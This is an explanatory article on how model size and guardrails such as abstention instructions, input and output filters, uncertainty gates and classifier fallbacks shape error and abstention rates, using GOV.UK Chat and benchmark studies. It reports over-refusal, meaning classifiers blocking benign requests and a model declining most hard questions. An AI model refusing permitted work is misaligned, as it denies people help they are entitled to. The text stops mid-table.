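# How model size and output guardrails affect errors and abstention in language models

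## What is being compared when model size is set against guardrails?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its predictions depend on its parameters, numbers that training adjusts to fit a very large body of text. People ask these models factual questions every day, and some of the answers are false, often stated as confidently as the true ones. Developers have two broad ways to reduce how many false answers users see. They can train a larger model, in the hope that it will retain more facts, or they can add guardrails to an existing model, which are checks and instructions that stop, replace or redirect some of its answers.

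In May 2026 the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British body that publishes tax guidance, tested GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers questions from the UK government's published guidance. One test question, described in LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), was whether capital gains tax would be due if someone gave a house to their sister. The correct answer is that it may be. UK tax rules generally treat such a gift as a disposal at market value, so the giver can owe tax even though no money has changed hands. The chatbot wrongly answered that no capital gains tax would arise.

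The exchange could have ended in three other ways. The model could have abstained by replying that the guidance it was given did not settle the point. It could have refused because its operator does not allow it to give tax advice, even if it had the rule available. Or the model could have written an answer, right or wrong, that a separate program acting as an outside filter blocked and replaced with a standard notice. The user gets no answer in all three cases, and a simple count of unanswered questions does not distinguish between them.

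Model size affects which facts a model can reproduce from its parameters, while a guardrail affects which of the model's answers reach the user. A larger model may have retained the market-value rule when a smaller one did not, and so answer correctly where the smaller one was wrong. A guardrail can withhold the false reply about the house, but the user still does not learn the rule, and the same check may withhold a correct reply on another occasion. Dong, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding large language models*, make a similar distinction. They count hallucination (fluent statements without a basis in fact) and uncertainty among the things a guardrail may have to control, but leave out accuracy as arguably the model's job. They concede that the border is not clear-cut. The two jobs overlap because a check that removes mostly false answers also raises the accuracy of the answers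 that remain.

GOV.UK Chat also uses retrieval-augmented generation, which is separate from both model size and guardrails. Before the model writes its answer, software searches a store of GOV.UK pages for passages close in meaning to the question and adds them to the model's input. A model that had not retained the market-value rule could still state it if the search found the right page.

### What counts as size

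Model size is the number of trained parameters. For a conventional "dense" model one figure is enough, because every parameter takes part in computing every token. Many recent models are instead mixtures of experts, whose workings *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) sets out. In each layer of an ordinary model, a block called the feed-forward network transforms the internal representation of each token. A mixture of experts replaces that block with several parallel ones, the experts, and adds a router that scores them afresh for every token. Only the *k* experts with the highest scores run, and the layer adds up their outputs:

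y = Σ gᵢ(h) · Eᵢ(h), summed over the *k* chosen experts

Here *h* is the token's representation, Eᵢ(h) is the output of expert *i*, and gᵢ(h) is the weight the router assigns to that expert. The model does not run the other experts on that token. Its total parameters are all the parameters it stores, and its active parameters are the ones it uses for any one token.

A model's total parameter count can be far larger than the number active for each token. DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese developer, lists 1.6 trillion parameters for its V4-Pro model, with 49 billion active, and 285 billion for the smaller V4-Flash, with 13 billion active. The active count can also differ between input and output. V4.1-Flash, released in September, has 552 billion parameters in total, with 8 billion active on the input and 16 billion on the output (DeepSeek, 2026). It has nearly twice as many total parameters as V4-Flash,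 but fewer are active while it processes the input.

A clean test of size would train one architecture on the same text in the same way and vary only the parameter count. Published comparisons seldom do this, because developers build models to be used and choose the data and methods that suit each one. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) shows that training data can vary even within one family. Google trained the 1-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens, the 4-billion model on 4 trillion, the 12-billion model on 12 trillion and the 27-billion model on 14 trillion. The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest and trained on seven times as much text. If it gets more facts right, either difference could be the reason. Google also trained the family by distillation, in which a model learns to match the word probabilities of a separate "teacher" model, so some of what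 a small Gemma model learned came from a model outside the comparison.

Comparisons across model generations involve even more differences besides size. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4-Flash outperforms the older, larger V3.2 on most tests, and attributes this to architecture, better data and improvements in training. DeepSeek also reports that V4.1-Flash outperforms V4-Pro on benchmarks, though V4-Pro has about three times as many total parameters. It attributes this to new pretraining methods and more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs.

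That last ingredient is part of post-training, the training that follows a model's first pass over text and shapes how it answers, declines and reasons. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) explains that some researchers write or rewrite training examples so that the target reply to certain questions is an abstention. Models of different sizes from different companies will almost always differ in this training too, so a difference in how often they abstain may have nothing to do with size.

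### Guardrails in the order in which they act

The Government Digital Service, which builds GOV.UK Chat, publishes many of its design decisions, so readers can follow a question through the system. GOV.UK Chat officially launched in the GOV.UK app on 14 May 2026. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) lists as one of its safeguards that the chatbot does not attempt to give advice.

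One guardrail is an instruction to abstain, which is text that the operator adds to the model's input before any question arrives, telling it to decline when it lacks grounds for an answer. It does not check questions or answers, and it works only as far as the model follows it. According to Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), GOV.UK Chat is instructed to base answers only on GOV.UK guidance. Where the guidance does not hold a complete answer, the system gives a partial one and points to the most relevant page. The official record of the system from October 2025, Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat*, adds that the model is asked to ignore its training data. A model cannot do that literally, since the parameters that hold the facts also produce the sentences. The user sees any limit on the answer stated in ordinary prose.

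An input filter checks the question before the model composes an answer. The simplest one in GOV.UK Chat uses pattern matching to find phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers. If it finds one, the system rejects the question and tells the user. Someone who pasted an email address into the question about the house would get no answer, even if the system could have answered it well. Another check uses a language model to look for jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick the system into breaking its rules. A router also sorts messages into categories, such as greetings, requests for advice and questions that GOV.UK content can answer, and chooses how to reply to each. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs checks on everything its Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models take in, including files and web search results. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation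 with Opus 5*, content that the user never typed can therefore set off a check.

After a model produces an answer, an uncertainty gate can withhold it if a measure of doubt or missing support exceeds a threshold. The measure might be based on the probability the model assigned to its own words, or on disagreement among several attempts at the same question. Dong and colleagues describe TruLens, an open-source toolkit that uses a second model to score "groundedness", how closely an answer keeps to its source material. TruLens only reports the score, but a developer who withholds every answer below a chosen score has built an uncertainty gate. The user then reads an abstention that the model did not write. The Government Digital Service scores groundedness when it evaluates GOV.UK Chat. In its record, the Service also mentions assessing whether the system is likely to be able to answer a live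 question, but this happens before there is an answer to measure.

A safety filter blocks requests or answers judged harmful, whether or not they are true. The GOV.UK Chat team developed its filter on answers in response to red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. According to the design decision, *Output guardrails* (2024), the tests had exposed problems that the team did not believe better prompts could solve. The team considered three options. Making a separate call to a language model for each rule would have been transparent and flexible, but slower and more expensive. Putting all the rules into one prompt and making a single call would save time and money, but such a complex prompt might fail. Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on examples made for the purpose, promised accuracy but needed a large set of examples and repeated training. With a live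 pilot approaching, the team chose the single call, which went to OpenAI's GPT-4o after the main model had produced its answer.

The team also had to choose between telling users which rule a blocked answer had broken and showing them one general message. It chose the general message, so users cannot tell whether the withheld answer gave illegal advice or merely contained a phone number. For live use, the team worried most about false positives, acceptable answers that the filter blocks by mistake, because each one narrows what the service can do. It was prepared to tolerate missed bad answers in a closed pilot.

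Much of that design was still in place in April 2026. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* describes a language model call that checks the finished answer against a set of rules and returns either a clean result or the numbers of the rules the answer broke. The categories it mentions include personal data, advice on anything illegal, and political rhetoric. GPT-4o was no longer in use by then. The October 2025 record lists Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the model that both writes and checks the answers.

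When a filter fires, a fallback sends the request to another, usually less capable, model instead of returning nothing. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes safety classifiers, small AI systems that check requests to Fable 5 and its outputs for restricted biology. When one fires, the request goes to Opus 5. In Anthropic's apps, the user sees a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered, and the conversation stays with the less capable model unless the user switches back. Some blocks have no fallback. For example, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 return nothing when someone tries to extract their internal reasoning. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar fallback for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, in which monitors route suspicious traffic to the older GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cyber tasks. With some later models, OpenAI shows a message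 that a request needs additional safety checks and offers a retry with a faster model that may be less capable.

A fallback also changes which model's knowledge goes into the answer, which matters when counting errors. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn developers to record which model answered, because statistics kept under the requested model's name will be wrong whenever a fallback occurs.

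### Abstention, refusal and truth

*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes refusal from abstention by cause. A model refuses when it declines a harmful or disallowed request for safety reasons, even if it could comply, as when it declines to write working malware. It abstains when it lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer, perhaps because evidence is missing or the question rests on a false premise. For example, a model abstains if it replies that it cannot tell how much tax is due on a house because it was given no figures.

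The wording of a reply can mislead. Lim and colleagues altered the internal activity of several models to push them towards refusal or abstention, then asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony (Cleopatra). When pushed towards refusal, Llama 3.1 output "I can't provide information on that", which could equally be the output of a model that lacked the answer. When pushed towards abstention, it output the false claim that there was no record of any such person, worded as an abstention.

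Researchers also use these terms differently. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey, defines abstention as any refusal to answer a query, including refusals because of potential harm. An abstention rate based on that definition includes replies that Lim and colleagues would exclude. Software can also give the same label to refusals with different causes. When a developer calls Fable 5 directly, a classifier block and a refusal by the model itself both return the stop reason "refusal", and only another field shows which classifier, if any, was responsible.

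Users cannot easily tell a refusal from a block. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are likely benign, as a safety margin, and that users experience this as the model refusing reasonable requests. Refusing or blocking a harmless request is usually called over-refusal.

Safety filters of this kind test for harm, so they can pass a false statement that is inoffensive. The reply about the sister's house, as LITRG reports it, contained no personal data, nothing about breaking the law and no politics. GOV.UK Chat releases an answer only after the guardrails have passed it, so they had presumably passed this false reply. To catch the error, the checking model would have needed the market-value rule, or a page that stated it, and an instruction to compare the reply with the rule. A filter can also stop answers that are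 true. Anthropic withholds Fable 5's help with virology and toxicology because it could help someone develop a biological weapon, and a correct protocol would help that person more than a mistaken one.

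## How are errors, abstention and coverage measured?

A researcher puts *N* questions to a model, compares each reply with a reference answer and sorts the results into four groups. Let *c* be the number of correct replies, *p* the number partly correct, *i* the number incorrect, and *a* the number of questions that got no answer, either because the model abstained or because a gate withheld its reply. Then *c* + *p* + *i* + *a* = *N*. Most published measures are fractions built from these counts, and two measures can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders because they have different denominators.

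### The AA-Omniscience test

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, sorts replies this way. Its original 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). An automated agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 drew the questions from authoritative sources, then rewrote or discarded any that were ambiguous or too dependent on one source. For example, a question asking which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law became one about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The developers also tested the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure they were hard enough, so a model that gets 40% of them wrong would probably do much better on everyday questions.

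Models take the test without search tools or documents. The prompt instructs them to give just the answer and, if they don't know it, to make that clear, adding that this is better than giving a wrong answer. This instruction to abstain acts as a light guardrail, so every published score measures a model with that guardrail in place.

A second model then grades each reply. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. A reply of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct because it lacks the required detail, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it cannot be certain without checking a source, the grade is "not attempted". The boundaries between the grades are somewhat arbitrary. In one example from the grader's instructions, "1.5" is incorrect for a software version whose full number is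 1.5.0, though it could have been graded partly correct. In another, a model replies that it does not know who proposed a thought experiment but offers two possible names, one of them right, and the grade is "not attempted".

The "not attempted" group also includes refusals, so the count *a* combines two outcomes that Lim and colleagues distinguish. This hardly affects results for questions about coal or contract law, but it could matter in a test where a safety filter blocks many questions. Artificial Analysis acknowledges in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* that scores may fall when every available service for a model blocks a question, but describes the effect as not material.

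In October 2026 Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which has 3,000 questions. The firm removed the questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had made public, and added new ones. The index is now called the Net Score, and the grader is GPT-5.6 Luna instead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the original study used. Most models score lower on the new version because the questions are harder, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

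### Six measures and one example

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / N | Correct answers as a share of all questions |
| Coverage | (c + p + i) / N | Share of questions that get an answer |
| Error share | i / N | Wrong answers as a share of all questions |
| Selective accuracy | c / (c + p + i) | Correct answers as a share of answers given |
| Hallucination rate (AA-Omniscience) | i / (p + i + a) | Wrong answers as a share of replies that were not fully correct |
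| Index (AA-Omniscience) | 100(c − i) / (c + p + i + a) | Correct minus wrong answers, on a scale from −100 to 100 |

Suppose a small and a large model are asked the same 1,000 questions, and no reply is partly correct. The small model gets 300 right and 400 wrong, and abstains on 300. The large one gets 500 right and 400 wrong, and abstains on 100. A developer then adds an uncertainty gate to the small model. The gate withholds 250 of the model's 400 wrong answers and 50 of its 300 right ones.

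| | Small model | Large model | Small model with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 300 | 500 | 250 |
| Wrong | 400 | 400 | 150 |
| No answer | 300 | 100 | 600 |
| Accuracy | 30% | 50% | 25% |
| Coverage | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Error share | 40% | 40% | 15% |
| Selective accuracy | 42.9% | 55.6% | 62.5% |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 80% | 20% |
| Index | −10 | +10 | +10 |

The hallucination rate measures how often a model answers wrongly on the questions it does not get right. It is a reasonable measure of the tendency to guess, but not of the chance of getting a wrong answer, which is the error share. Both ungated models give 400 wrong answers on this set, an error share of 40%. Their hallucination rates are 57% for the small model and 80% for the large one, because the small model fails to answer 700 questions correctly and the large one only 500. Multiplying the hallucination rate by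 the share of questions not answered correctly gives the error share, which for the large model is 80% × 50% = 40%.

A model that knows very little can also have a very low hallucination rate if it abstains almost every time it lacks the answer. In September 2026, the lowest rate on the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* was 1%, achieved by MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters.

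The index rises from −10 for the ungated small model to +10 for the large one, because the large model gives 200 more correct answers and no more wrong ones. But the gated small model also scores +10, although it answers only 40% of the questions and the large model answers 90%. Its users get half as many correct answers and well under half as many wrong ones. Whether they are better off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, and in the index one wrong answer always cancels one right one. The large model would score higher than the gated small model under any lighter penalty and lower under any heavier one. Jackson and colleagues mention half a point as a possible future penalty, which would put the large model at 30 and the gated small one at 17.5.

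A model that abstained on every question would score 0 on the index. It would have ranked 4th of 36 when AA-Omniscience launched, since only three models scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and point out that no model abstained on every question. The most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of Artificial Analysis's broader Intelligence Index. According to Artificial Analysis, accuracy counts for 10% and one minus the hallucination rate for 5%. With these weights, the large model in the example would score 6.0 of the 15 points and the gated small model 6.5, so they would no longer tie. The ungated small model would score 5.1, and a model that abstained on everything would score 5.0.

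The term "hallucination rate" has no fixed meaning. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) uses it for the error share, which is wrong answers divided by all questions, so the small model's rate would be 40%. *KGHaluBench* (2026) also reports hallucinations as a share of all responses. It tested how well Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B described people and things, and for each model 38.8% of responses matched the reference description. Their hallucination rates were 30.0% and 58.7% respectively, because the Llama model abstained far more often. Under the AA-Omniscience definition, these rates would be 49% and 96%.

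*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) uses "hallucination" to mean answering when the model should have abstained, and counts correct abstentions towards accuracy. One of its tests has 100 questions for which the model gets no supporting evidence and should always abstain, so a program that printed "ABSTAIN" every time would be 100% accurate.

### When is an abstention right?

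The four counts do not show whether a model abstained on the right questions. Measuring that requires questions labelled by whether the model should answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) assembles 20 datasets of such questions. In one example, a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg/kg of prednisone asks how much to give. The model should abstain because the dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner has not mentioned.

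Abstention recall is the share of questions a model should not answer on which it abstains. Abstention precision is the share of its abstentions that fall on those questions. Suppose 400 of 1,000 questions have no answer, and a model abstains on 240 of those and on 60 that do have answers. Its recall is 240/400, or 60%, and its precision is 240/300, or 80%. Kirichenko and colleagues focus on recall because precision was close to 100% for most models on most of the datasets.

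*Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) uses "precision" to mean the share of a model's answers that are correct, counting any answer to an unanswerable question as wrong. It also reports how often the model picks the right option when there is one, and how often it abstains when there is none. Both figures are needed because a change can improve one and worsen the other. On multiple-choice questions about Carnatic music, a strongly worded instruction to abstain raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on unanswerable questions from 33% to 62% but lowered its accuracy on answerable ones from 48% to 38%.

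*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) likewise uses separate measures for answering when the model should abstain and for abstaining needlessly. In one of the conditions where the model should abstain, any answer counts as a failure, even if it matches the reference answer. The study reports these matching answers separately.

None of these labels quite fits the 1,000-question example. All of its questions have answers, so AbstentionBench would count every abstention as a mistake, even though abstaining is sensible when the model does not know the answer. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) addresses this with a hypothetical oracle that labels each question as known or unknown to the model. These labels change with the model, since a large model may know a fact that a small one does not. That is not a problem when comparing methods built on the same model, as that study does,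 but it makes comparisons across model sizes awkward.

A more practical way to check a gate is to grade the answers it withheld. The gate in the example withheld 300 answers, of which 250 (83%) were wrong. It withheld 250 of the small model's 400 wrong answers and 50 of its 300 right ones.

A safety filter that blocked every request would stop all the harmful ones, so testers also have to send harmless requests, preferably some that resemble harmful ones in topic or wording. The over-refusal rate is the share of these harmless requests that the system refuses or blocks. It doesn't measure what share of the blocked requests were harmless, which also depends on how common harmful requests are. For example, if one request in 1,000 is harmful, a filter that blocks 95% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones will block 95 harmful and 999 harmless requests out of 100,000. About 91% of the blocked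 requests are then harmless, even though the over-refusal rate is 1%.

### The risk–coverage curve

The measures so far describe a system at one setting, whereas a developer can make a gate as strict or as lenient as the service requires. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) sets out the usual way to describe all the settings at once. A scorer gives each answer a confidence between 0 and 1, and the gate releases only the answers that reach a threshold τ. Each threshold yields two numbers:

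coverage(τ) = answers released / all questions

selective risk(τ) = wrong answers released / answers released

The risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold τ moves from 0 to 1. If the confidence scores help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, risk falls as the gate becomes stricter and coverage shrinks. If the scores are no better than random numbers, the curve is flat, because the gate withholds equal shares of the right and wrong answers. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, where lower is better, but this area gives equal weight to every level of coverage, including levels no one would use in a real service.

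In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare two hypothetical models to show why single scores cannot replace the curve. The first answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the second answers 80% and gets 90% right. Measured over all questions, the first has an error rate of 0.05% and an accuracy of 4.95%, and the second has an error rate of 8% and an accuracy of 72%. Neither measure shows which model is better at separating its correct answers from its wrong ones, since the second might also be right 99% of the time if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers. Even withholding answers at random would reduce the error rate over all questions.

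Zhang and colleagues compare systems' error rates at equal coverage, meaning that the systems answer the same share of questions. A model that has learned in training when to abstain usually has only one coverage level, so they adjust the gated system's threshold until its coverage matches.

In the 1,000-question example, the gated small model gives 400 answers, 150 of them wrong. A fair comparison would add a gate to the large model that withholds 500 of its 900 answers, leaving it with 400 too. If that gate chose at random, about 178 of the remaining answers would be wrong, slightly more than the small model's 150. To match the small model, 50% of the answers the gate withheld would have to be wrong, compared with 44% for random choice and 83% for the small model's gate. A very weak gate would therefore be enough to bring the large model level, and a moderately good one would put it clearly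 ahead, which the tied scores of +10 don't show.

At a fixed coverage, a system can make fewer errors in only two ways. It can answer better, or it can choose better which answers to withhold. Zhang and colleagues turn this into an exact formula for the risk *r* at coverage *k* (the letter *c* already stands for correct answers here):

r(k) = r₀/k − G_ans − ((1 − k)/k) · G_dis

r₀ is the error rate of the original model when it answers everything. G_ans is the net number of corrected answers (wrong answers that became right minus right answers that became wrong) divided by the number of questions still answered. G_dis is the share of unanswered questions that the original model would have got wrong.

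For example, a model might answer all 1,000 questions and get 400 wrong. If a gate then withholds 500 of those answers, 350 of them wrong, coverage is 0.5, r₀ is 0.4 and G_dis is 0.7. G_ans is zero because the gate does not alter any answer. The formula gives 0.8 − 0 − 0.7 = 0.1, which matches the 50 wrong answers among the 500 that remain. Replacing the model with a larger one changes the answers, so it can also alter G_ans.

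One can use the curve to compare coverage at a fixed error rate or error rates at a fixed coverage. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) makes both comparisons across languages for a single model, GPT-6 Luna. On MASSIVE, a set of requests to a voice assistant, the study set a separate threshold for each language so that about 5% of the accepted decisions were wrong. The model could then handle 80% of requests in English, 14 percentage points more than in the average language. On XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, no threshold brought the error rate down to 5% in any language, so the study fixed coverage at 50% instead. The error rate was then 8% in English and 29% in Urdu, the highest of any language.

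### How reliable are model judges?

All of these figures depend on replies being labeled correctly, and in large studies another language model usually does the labeling. This judge receives the question, the reply and normally a reference answer, and returns a label. Kirichenko and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a fairly small model, both to detect abstentions and, with a different prompt, to mark answers right or wrong. The prompt for detecting abstentions describes what to look for in each kind of question. One example is the question of whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds, where a reply counts as an abstention if it points out that leopards have no wings or simply refuses to help. The benchmark excludes safety-related prompts, but the judge can still count a reply worded as a refusal as an abstention.

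To test the judge, they labelled 300 replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B by hand, using half to refine the judge and half for the final check. The judge agreed with the human labels 88% of the time. It found 83% of the abstentions, and 86% of the replies it flagged were abstentions. When GPT-4o was the judge, it agreed with the human labels 89% of the time. It found fewer of the abstentions (77%), but 96% of the replies it flagged were correct. With about 150 replies in the final check, the margin of error on the 88% is roughly five points either way.

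The 300 replies were a deliberate mix of the judge's likely successes and failures, so agreement across the whole benchmark could be higher or lower than 88%. The judge's prompt also includes the label showing whether the model should have abstained, with a warning that the label may be noisy. If the label still sways the judge, the judge will tend to see abstentions where the model should have abstained and miss them where it should have answered, which would make models look better than they are.

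*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found 84% agreement between GPT-4o-mini and a human annotator on whether a model had abstained. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, only GPT-4o-mini labelled the response an abstention. The paper's grading prompt counts a wrong statement that begins "I'm not sure, but I think" as incorrect, whereas the AA-Omniscience grader might well record it as not attempted.

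When a judge grades answers as right or wrong, the direction of its mistakes can matter more than their number. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, the judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. It marked 10.8% of all answers wrong that the humans had marked right, often because they were true but not specific enough, and marked only 0.9% right that the humans had marked wrong. As a result, the model's accuracy was 62% according to the judge and 72% according to the humans. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), agreement between a GPT-5.6 Sol judge and human raters was only slightly higher, at 90–93%, but the judge's scores differed from the human ones by just 1.4 points on average, and the ranking of the four models was the same.

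Using several judges does not necessarily help, because averaging their judgments cannot remove an error they all share. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that judges given only a reference answer tend to mark down correct answers that the reference omits.

A strict judge also penalizes a system more when it answers more questions. If the judge from the legal study graded the 1,000-question example with the same error rates, it would mark 15% of the right answers wrong and about 3% of the wrong ones right. The large model would lose more right answers because it has more of them. Its index would fall from +10 to about −2, while the gated small model's would fall only to about +3.

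## Do larger models get more facts right?

Larger models usually get more facts right. On tests of recalling facts from their parameters, the larger models in a family almost always score higher than the smaller ones. But accuracy rises with the logarithm of size, so each equal gain requires multiplying the number of parameters by the same factor. Accuracy on common facts also improves at much smaller model sizes than accuracy on rare ones.

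### A test with scholarly references

Academic references are a convenient test of factual recall because anyone can look up whether a paper exists and who wrote it. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models to list references on 24 topics. The topics ranged from "energy", with 8.6 million works in the OpenAlex catalogue, to "school dropout prevention in rural areas", with 32. The prompt demanded ten references and no commentary, which left no room for a shorter list or an explanation. The models produced 8,913 of the 9,120 references requested and declined a topic only once. The results therefore show how often models are right when they have to answer, but not what they do when they are free to abstain.

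SourceVerify, an automated service, compared each reference with catalogues such as OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The title and the identifier (such as a DOI) each carry a weight of 0.25, the authors 0.20, and the year and the journal 0.15 each. A field that matches counts as +1 and one that contradicts the record as −1. If a model gives the right title, authors and year but the wrong journal and no identifier, the reference scores (0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.15) / 0.75, or 0.6. A language model, Kimi K2, then judged whether each paper was relevant to the topic. The product of the two scores is the "quality", which is between 0 and 1.

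One of the researchers co-founded SourceVerify, so the other four checked its verdicts by hand. They agreed with 94% of the verdicts. In all 17 disagreements, SourceVerify had failed to confirm a real paper, so the scores are more likely to be slightly low than slightly high.

Sixteen of the 38 models are dense, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, and their average quality rises almost linearly with the logarithm of size. In the Llama family, quality rises by 0.224 for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters would add about 0.38 (1.70 tenfold increases × 0.224). Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32. The 405B base model scored 0.64, a gain of 0.32, and Hermes, a fine-tuned version, scored 0.70, a gain of 0.38. SourceVerify fully verified 30% of the 8B model's references and 72% of the 405B base model's.

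The smallest models hardly recalled anything. Llama 3.2 1B produced 215 references, and SourceVerify could verify 22 of them. Eight of its nine political science references were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years.

Size was far from the only influence on scores. Llama 3.1 8B scored higher than Gemma 3 27B (0.22) and six times as high as Qwen3 8B, which is the same size. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.61, but its successor, Llama 3.3 70B, scored only 0.45. Parameter counts alone are therefore little help in choosing between model families.

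### Signal and interference

Smith and colleagues explain the pattern by the way a network stores concepts. It represents each concept as a direction in a space with a limited number of dimensions, *N*. The training text mentions far more concepts than there are dimensions, so the directions have to overlap, an arrangement known as superposition. When the model retrieves one concept, it gets that concept's own signal plus a little of every other concept whose direction overlaps with it. Two random directions in *N* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√N, which is 0.01 for 10,000 dimensions and 0.001 for a million. A larger model has more dimensions and so less interference. The signal, meanwhile, grows with *f*, the number of times the concept appears in the training text. Recall succeeds when the signal rises above the interference:

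signal(f) > 1/√N

The ratio of the two sides decides the outcome. The researchers assume that each side varies as a power of something they can observe. For interference this is *P*, the number of parameters in billions, and for the signal it is *S*, the number of scholarly works on the topic. Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a sum, and a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, keeps the result between 0 and 1. The fitted law is

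quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

When the sum is well below zero, quality stays near 0 and a somewhat larger model hardly improves it. Llama 3.2 1B is in this range. The curve is steepest when the sum is around zero, and it flattens again as quality approaches 1. The coefficients for size and frequency imply that a topic with a tenth as many works needs about twice as many parameters for the same quality, since 10^(0.46/1.48) ≈ 2.

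Over 384 combinations of model and topic, the law accounts for 60% of the variation in quality. Size alone accounts for 42%, and topic frequency adds 18 percentage points. Smith and colleagues caution that their data are consistent with a sigmoid but do not rule out other curves. They also cannot test their assumptions about signal and interference separately, because only the combined effect is visible. They could not inspect the training text, so they used the number of works on a topic as a stand-in. Developers also tend to change data and size together, so showing that frequency causes better recall would take an experiment that trained models on controlled numbers of mentions. The study tested only one kind of fact, references, in English and with a single prompt.

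### Short questions and many more models

A second study, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), covers more models and more kinds of fact. It tested 93 open-weight models, which anyone can download and whose sizes are public, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The 1,311 questions cover facts such as the year a university was founded or a computer scientist's research field. Accuracy rose by 15.9 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters, and size accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy between models (R² = 0.91).

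Part of that tight fit comes from how Li selected the questions. He tested them on six reference models of increasing size and dropped about 15% because a larger model had missed what a smaller one got right. This left questions on which size tends to help. Still, the R² was 0.90 on SimpleQA, a separate test of short factual questions that did not go through this filter, across the ten open models with published scores. *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) reran an earlier version of the analysis and judged about 9% of the questions ambiguous or wrong. Li had also used the results to estimate the undisclosed sizes of commercial models, but the figure for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion, and he conceded that the method could not yet size closed models reliably. Accuracy still rose with the logarithm of model size in all of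 Sturb and LawrenceC's checks.

Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models in Li's study, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in accuracy and active parameters for 41%. This makes sense if facts are spread over all the experts, since the router can select different ones for different questions. Sturb and LawrenceC note that the gap is partly a statistical artefact, because most of the active counts lie between 10 and 40 billion and so leave little variation to explain. The two counts were much closer in the typical error when predicting a model's size from its accuracy, which was a factor of 1.49 for total parameters and 1.69 for active ones. Smith and colleagues also found that mixture-of-experts models follow the general trend when plotted by total parameters. Developers can apparently make room for more facts by adding experts, without adding much computation per token.

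Newer models of a given size do not seem to know more of these facts than older ones. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found that accuracy at a fixed size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a test that relies more on scientific reasoning, accuracy rose by about 2 points a month in the same kind of comparison. Li argues that better training can fit a skill into fewer parameters, but a model has to store an arbitrary fact outright. Specifying a founding year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits, and earlier research estimated that these networks can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

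Li's scoring gives no credit for abstaining, so a low score can reflect caution rather than a lack of knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points below the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it declined to answer 85% of the questions in one of the harder groups, compared with 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Comparing models within one family removes some of the differences in training. *KoSimpleQA* (Ko, Chae and colleagues, 2025) tested several families on 938 short questions about Korean culture. Three of the families were multilingual (Gemma, Llama and Qwen) and the others were Korean.

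| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1B to 27B | 2.2% to 28.3% | 97.0% to 71.7% |
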